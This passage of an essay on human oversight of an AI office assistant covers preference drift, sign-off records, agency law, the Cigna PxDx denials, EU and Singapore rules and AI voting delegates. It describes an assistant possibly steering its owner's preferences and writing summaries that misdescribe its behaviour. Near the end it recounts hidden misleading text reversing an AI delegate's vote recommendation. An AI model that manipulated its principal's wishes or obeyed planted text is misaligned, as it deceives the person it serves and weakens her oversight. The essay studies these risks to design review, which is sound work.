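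Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better decisions where experts agree and paternalism where they don't. But the models' own position matched the experts' on all five expert topics, so the trustee may simply have replaced the voter's opinion with its own, whether or not experts agreed. The study doesn't show whether the trustee used good judgement or had a bias that happened to be right, and the researchers didn't ask real voters whether it had served them well.

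For the owner, the trustee role makes most sense where the facts are settled, such as how long to keep tax records. How warmly to write to her clients depends on what kind of firm she wants to run. An assistant that decided this for her would probably write the letters in its language model's default tone.

### Judging the change instead of the wish

Kanwal and Tran treat influence as unavoidable and not always bad. Their proposal, constructive alignment, aims to govern how preferences develop. They divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They also separate the system's actions from the way it presents information and choices, which designers control. For the small firm, that presentation includes the layout of the review screen.

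The system should improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within certain constraints. One is inner coherence, which limits conflict between the layers. If the owner values personal contact with clients but increasingly accepts standard letters because she is tired, her short-term wants and her values conflict, and the constraint would count this against the assistant. Another is reflective endorsement:

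regret about the whole history, judged from the final state of mind ≤ ε

where ε is the amount of regret that the designers tolerate.

This second constraint has the same flaw as final reward. In the letters example, the owner ends the year in the changed state of mind and regrets nothing, so the assistant passes. Kanwal and Tran add other requirements, including limits on manipulation and well-founded beliefs, and their proposal depends heavily on these to exclude such cases. They describe their mathematics as a sketch, and someone would still have to measure states of mind that nobody can observe directly and decide how much conflict or regret is too much. But they fairly object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, because inaction always passes its test.

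Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging an assistant by what a good assistant does, which would avoid choosing between a person's successive selves. They argue that rational choice theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, and that everyone affected should negotiate and agree on the standards for the assistant's role. When an employer changes her mind, a good secretary doesn't need a theory of personal identity. She mentions what the employer said in January, passes on a client's complaint, and then does as she is told. However, such standards are easier to apply to obvious acts, such as hiding a complaint, than to hundreds of small remarks about time saved.

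The secretary's example suggests giving each version of the owner a different role. The present owner gives the instructions. Her earlier views are considered because the software shows her the old rule and the reason for it before she replaces it, and sometimes makes her wait. The best way to serve the owner she would be with more information is to give her that information, so the assistant should tell her that two clients complained rather than guess what she would want if she knew.

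### What a reviewer could observe

The owner can't tell from her latest verdicts alone whether a change was considered or induced. The tests below are proposals, and each can mislead. A useful baseline is a sealed copy of her verdicts and reasons from before the assistant started work, or from its first month. It must be separate from the reference set, which has to follow her current wishes. Once or twice a year, she could judge 30 of the old cases again and look at the verdicts that have reversed.

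For each reversal, the log may show whether her preference or the assistant's behavior changed first. If she told the assistant in March that two clients had praised the standard letters, and it began to send more of them in April, the change probably came from her. It looks more suspicious if the assistant began sending them unasked and she objected for three months, then stopped objecting. The order of events isn't proof, because people often learn what they like by trying it.

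Her reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experiments on choice blindness found that people readily defend choices they never made. But a reason can contain a checkable claim. If she says that clients don't mind, she can read their replies, including any that the assistant summarised or left out. If her change of mind was considered, she should still hold the new view after reading them. She should see the replies alongside her January reasons and decide again a week later.

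The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose 12 of her preferences changed in a year, and 10 of those changes made previously unacceptable behaviour by the assistant acceptable. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 10 or more of the 12 would go in the assistant's favour only about 2 per cent of the time. This result would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove manipulation. She may have come to trust the assistant for good reasons, or got used to it as people do with new tools.

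Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person's wishes develop and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe the second course for a single owner, but an experiment can come closer. The software could remove the assistant's remarks and recommendations from a random half of the letters she reviews. Suppose that after six months she has accepted 57 of 60 letters with a remark and 42 of 60 without one. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, so the remarks were affecting her verdicts. If there is no gap, the remarks may still have changed her view of letters in general. To test for that, she could borrow the method of the Facebook study and write to her clients herself for a month before judging the old cases again.

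The release of GPT-4o is a reason to ask someone else as well. The users in the trial liked the new version, and the doubts came from testers who compared its behaviour with a written standard. In the small firm, an employee who doesn't use the assistant could compare 20 client letters from January and 20 from June, undated and in random order, with what the owner wrote in January about how she wants to treat her clients. The employee can tell the owner how far the firm has moved from her old view, but can't decide whether her new one is right.

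## What does a sign-off certify?

After a review, the owner decides whether the assistant may carry on and records the decision with a signature or a click. This sign-off can mean at least four things. If the screen has one button for all of them, nobody can tell afterwards which she meant.

| What she signs | What her signature can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 reviewed decisions | Her verdict on each of the 50 | The 1,950 she did not see |
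| A summary of her preferences | That she agrees with the wording | Whether the assistant acts on it |
| The written rules | What the assistant must and must not do | How the language model reads them, and cases they don't cover |
| Authority for April | That the assistant may act, within limits, until a certain date | Whether its decisions will be right |

Only the last is a permission. The other three are reasons for giving it.

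### The unseen decisions and the updated assistant

Suppose there were 80 mistakes in March, and the owner catches the two in her sample. The other 78 letters, bookings and purchases are still wrong after she signs off. Her verdicts help her estimate how many mistakes there are, but they don't make any of them acceptable. If a client complains about a letter of 12 March, she can say she approved it only if it was in her sample.

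The sample also comes from a slightly different system than the one she is authorising. By the time she signs, the software has rewritten the note about train tickets, and the updated assistant has not yet made any real decisions, so the evidence that the update works comes from replaying the reference set. The March sample is still good evidence about the parts that stayed the same.

Some of April's work may be of a kind the assistant didn't do in March. Permission to handle "mail, bookings and purchases" covers the annual renewal of the firm's insurance, even if the assistant has never dealt with it. The owner can leave such jobs out of the scope until she has looked at the notes the assistant would use for them.

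### Checking the assistant's summary

A half-page summary of the owner's preferences is much quicker to read than 50 log entries. But the assistant writes the summary from its notes and may leave out one that affects many decisions. Even an accurate summary may have little effect on what the assistant does. The owner's agreement doesn't show that the summary is accurate either, because people can fail to notice when they are shown a choice they didn't make (choice blindness).

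One way to check the summary is to give it to a different language model, or to someone who doesn't know the assistant, along with the circumstances of 40 randomly drawn decisions. The reader predicts what the assistant did in each case from the summary and the circumstances. If the summary gives a clear answer in all 40 cases but the assistant did something else in six, the summary misdescribes about 15 per cent of decisions, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 30 per cent. The owner needs to look only at those six. In each, either the summary is incomplete or the assistant is breaking a rule she believes it follows.

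This test checks the summary against the assistant's behaviour, not her wishes, so "books the cheapest fare" would have passed in March.

### What the signer has to know

The law has long dealt with a similar problem. When an agent acts without authority, the principal can ratify the act, meaning she adopts it afterwards and the law treats it as if she had authorised it from the start. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of American common law, a ratification does not bind someone who didn't know the material facts and was unaware that she didn't know them.

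Suppose a human office manager who may spend up to £200 orders a printer for £800. The owner sees the entry "new printer, £800" and approves it. Nobody has told her that the contract also obliges the firm to buy toner from the same dealer for three years. Under the American rule, her approval doesn't bind her. If she knew there were terms she hadn't read and approved the order anyway, a court could find that she had accepted the risk. She also couldn't keep the printer and reject the toner clause, because section 4.07 requires a ratification to cover the whole transaction.

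A monthly sign-off based on a sample is like approving the order without reading its terms. The owner knows she has not seen 1,950 of the decisions, so she is accepting a risk rather than approving each decision. A sign-off based on a misleading summary is more like approving the order with the hidden toner clause, because she doesn't know what is missing. The record should therefore show what information she had when she signed.

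The analogy is limited because the Restatement defines an agent as a person, which in law includes companies but not software. A supplier may be able to hold the firm to an order that the assistant placed, regardless of what the owner knew about it.

Agency law also relies on the principal watching the agent, and in *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that this will work for AI. Complete monitoring is rarely possible even with human agents, because it costs too much or requires the skill the principal hired the agent for, and some decisions, such as investment advice, can't be judged at the time. AI agents are harder to monitor because of their speed, scale and unpredictable behaviour. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they have the same weaknesses, and if they make people trust the system more, a failure does more damage. Even successful monitoring only identifies problems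 and does not prevent or punish them.

Part of this argument is weak for the small firm, because the owner can judge her own train tickets better than any machine. But the cost of monitoring is still an obstacle for her, and a review that finds mistakes achieves little unless she can act on it. Kolt explains that fines and damaged reputations are unlikely to deter software that doesn't value money or standing. Her remaining options are to correct the assistant or withdraw its authority.

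### 1.2 seconds per signature

The American health insurer Cigna is a well-documented example of sign-off with little review. *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, described a system called PxDx. Its software flags claims for tests and procedures that Cigna doesn't accept for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches, without seeing patient records.

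Company documents obtained by ProPublica show that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At that speed, the owner of the small firm would finish her monthly review in one minute. "We literally click and submit," said a former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

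Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests, and the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. Cigna's response doesn't explain what the doctors' signatures were for. Patients could still receive an unexpected bill, and many American states require a doctor to make the final decision on a denial.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They allege that doctors used the system to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review", according to the May 2025 joint scheduling report in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna*. A judge rejected some claims as too late and found that three plaintiffs lacked standing to argue that PxDx had denied their treatment, but let the rest of the case continue, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.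 The two sides were still gathering evidence on 24 August 2026, when a joint stipulation reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They had also agreed to coordinate the questioning of witnesses with a second class action in Connecticut. The court has not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful.

One signature on a rule is enough to approve a batch of cases if the rule is sound and every case fits it. According to the former employees, the doctors were in effect applying a rule, but their signatures implied a medical judgement on each patient.

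### Who takes the blame

A signature also helps determine who is held responsible when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human absorbs the blame, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but not whether the valve had closed. It was still open, and much of the blame fell on the operators who had been misled.

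Someone who signs can also face pressure not to check carefully. PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, republished the account of a Cigna medical director who risked losing her job unless she worked faster. She felt her cases were too important to rush, and the files she received increasingly contained errors that could lead to wrongful denials.

Not everyone who signs should be excused. A doctor who could have opened a file and didn't bears some responsibility. Elish's argument applies to people who have less control in practice than on paper. If the owner asks an employee to sign off the assistant in her place, the employee needs enough time to read the sample and the power to stop the assistant without asking the owner first, because otherwise the arrangement mainly gives the firm somebody to blame.

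### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

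An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the law had entered into force. An assistant that handles mail and train tickets is unlikely to count as high-risk, but it could if the owner also let it sort job applications. Neither article sets an end date for an approval.

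Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The phrase "meaningful human involvement" comes from regulators' interpretation of the article, not from its text. Official guidelines require more than a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The United Kingdom added the phrase to its version of the law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

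A monthly review therefore can't provide human involvement in decisions outside its sample. If the assistant turned down 40 job applicants and the owner reviewed one of them, the other 39 would still have received an automated decision. To avoid this, she would have to consider each refusal before it took effect, and an average of 1.2 seconds would hardly be enough.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They set out what MAS expects of all financial institutions, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). One part applies from October 2027 and the rest from October 2028. Institutions remain accountable for AI they buy from others. If they can't reduce its risk to an acceptable level, they should consider limiting, suspending or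 replacing it.

The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that each financial institution needs an inventory of its AI systems, listing their approved uses and the people accountable for them. Basic policies are enough for uses with little potential for harm, such as drafting e-mails. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need.

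An earlier MAS paper on agents, published in July 2026, comes closer to describing what a sign-off contains. It proposes a framework called SAFR, which covers what an agent may do, how software assesses each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and what records to keep. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that the framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

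### A record for the small firm

The owner needs something much shorter than a bank's inventory. The record below would fit on one screen, and the software could fill in most of it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model and software in use since February; notes and rules as of 1 April |
| Scope | Mail, bookings and purchases up to £200; no contracts, no payments to new accounts |
| Sample | 50 of 2,000 decisions in March, 25 of them random and 25 costly or hard to undo; reviewed in 55 minutes |
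| Errors found | One ticket that was not exchangeable and one double booking; 8 of 20 planted errors caught since November |
| Changes made | Exchangeable tickets for client journeys; four of 200 reference cases changed, all as intended |
| Not checked | Insurance renewal, year-end presents |
| Expiry | 30 April, or at once if the model, the tools or the permissions change |
| If nobody signs | Routine work continues for seven days, then the assistant only writes drafts |
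| Signed | The owner, 1 April, for authority to act in April |

The result for the planted errors is a reminder that she probably missed some real ones. Time spent is a crude measure, because a slow reviewer may still be inattentive, but reviewing 50 decisions in one minute would be a clear warning. The list of things she didn't check limits her sign-off to what she looked at.

She should also note what each limit is for. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk a human checkpoint controls. His company sells to such banks, but the advice is sensible. The ban on payments to new accounts, for example, exists because she can't get the money back. If her bank offered a 24-hour cancellation period, she could reconsider that limit alone.

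### If nobody signs

A busy owner will sometimes miss a review. The software can then renew the assistant's authority automatically or let it lapse.

With the figures used earlier to find the best review interval, drift has a 26 per cent chance of starting within 30 days and costs £20 a day until someone finds it. If the assistant's authority renews by default and the owner skips a review that would have found drift, the drift runs for another month. Skipping a review therefore costs an average of 26 per cent of £600, or about £155. If the authority lapses instead, the assistant has to ask her about everything. Answering 67 requests a day at 20 seconds each takes 22 minutes, worth about £15. Lapsing is therefore cheaper only if she does the review within ten days.

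The calculation leaves out two risks. Default renewal can go on for many months, because nothing reminds the owner that she has stopped reviewing, and the harm from undiscovered drift grows with each renewal. Lapsing, on the other hand, may push her into signing without reading, for example if the assistant stops on the morning of a client visit and she needs her ticket. The software should therefore warn her a week ahead and offer a short extension that she can't mistake for a review.

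How long the assistant may keep working after a sign-off expires can also depend on the type of work. Paper orders can continue for a week, because a wrong one costs little, but purchases from new suppliers should stop the same day. The assistant also needs instructions for unfinished business, such as a hotel room it has reserved but not yet paid for.

Human agents need a fixed expiry date less than AI systems do. Under the Restatement, as Kolt notes, an agency relationship may also end when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A human assistant who hears that the owner has fallen out with a supplier stops ordering from that supplier. Language models often fail to draw such conclusions, as the HorizonBench results showed, and an expiry date partly makes up for this.

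The payment system and the mail account have to enforce the date, because the assistant may fail to retrieve a note of it. Also, under section 3.11 of the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, so suppliers who reasonably believe that the agent may still order can hold the principal to the order. By the same logic, the owner is safer if the assistant loses access to the firm's card on 30 April, and not only permission to use it.

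### AI delegates that vote

Default renewal is riskier when an agent votes for its principal, because the result also binds other people. NEAR, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on how to run it, plans to build such an agent. Near Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap* listed three products: a dashboard that evaluates proposals, due in late 2025; a delegate that votes based on those evaluations, due in early 2026; and an agent that admits and removes members of groups, due a few months later. By January 2026, the team had released an early version of the dashboard, but the delegate was still only planned.

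In the roadmap, tools for following the delegate's votes and reasoning, and for rating its votes, are later upgrades. The roadmap doesn't mention an end date for a delegation. Suppose 1,000 token holders with one vote each appoint the delegate, and 900 of them never check on it again. It would keep casting 1,000 votes, although only 100 people were still checking whether it represented them. One commenter on the roadmap thought it was too early to give an agent much voting power and suggested a limit.

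Experience with a related system suggests many people would stay away. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe Habermolt, a public platform they built in 2026. An agent interviews its user, joins online discussions on the user's behalf and helps to draft a joint statement. Users can come back and change what the agent said, and the platform then recalculates the result. Low and Duys first treated this review as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important step. They tried e-mailing each user the position that user was most likely to disagree with, but found getting people to return at least as hard as representing them faithfully. They give no figures for how many users returned. They warn that if nobody returns, the agent ends up reflecting the company that built its language model.

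Learning what someone would prefer does not give a delegate a mandate to act for them. A delegate that predicted every vote correctly would still need its user's permission, and accurate predictions don't renew an old permission.

An agent that is accurate on ordinary proposals can still be manipulated. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes giving an agent his views on how companies should be run. On a contested shareholder proposal at Microsoft, it recommended the vote he would have cast, for his reasons. He then hid misleading text in the proposal, and the agent recommended the opposite. He found the trick in about ten minutes and doesn't intend to let the agent vote unsupervised again soon. This was an informal test by one person, who discloses consulting income from Meta and a cryptocurrency investor. Still, a principal who had approved the agent after reading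 a sample of ordinary votes would have had no warning of this weakness.

A delegation could end after each round of votes unless the token holder renews it, and the software could show the holder a few of the delegate's past votes before they decide. If the holder doesn't renew, the natural fallback is to abstain. But if a vote needs a minimum turnout, many lapsed delegations could block decisions that most holders support. Counting lapsed delegations towards the turnout but not towards either side would avoid this, but it would overstate participation.
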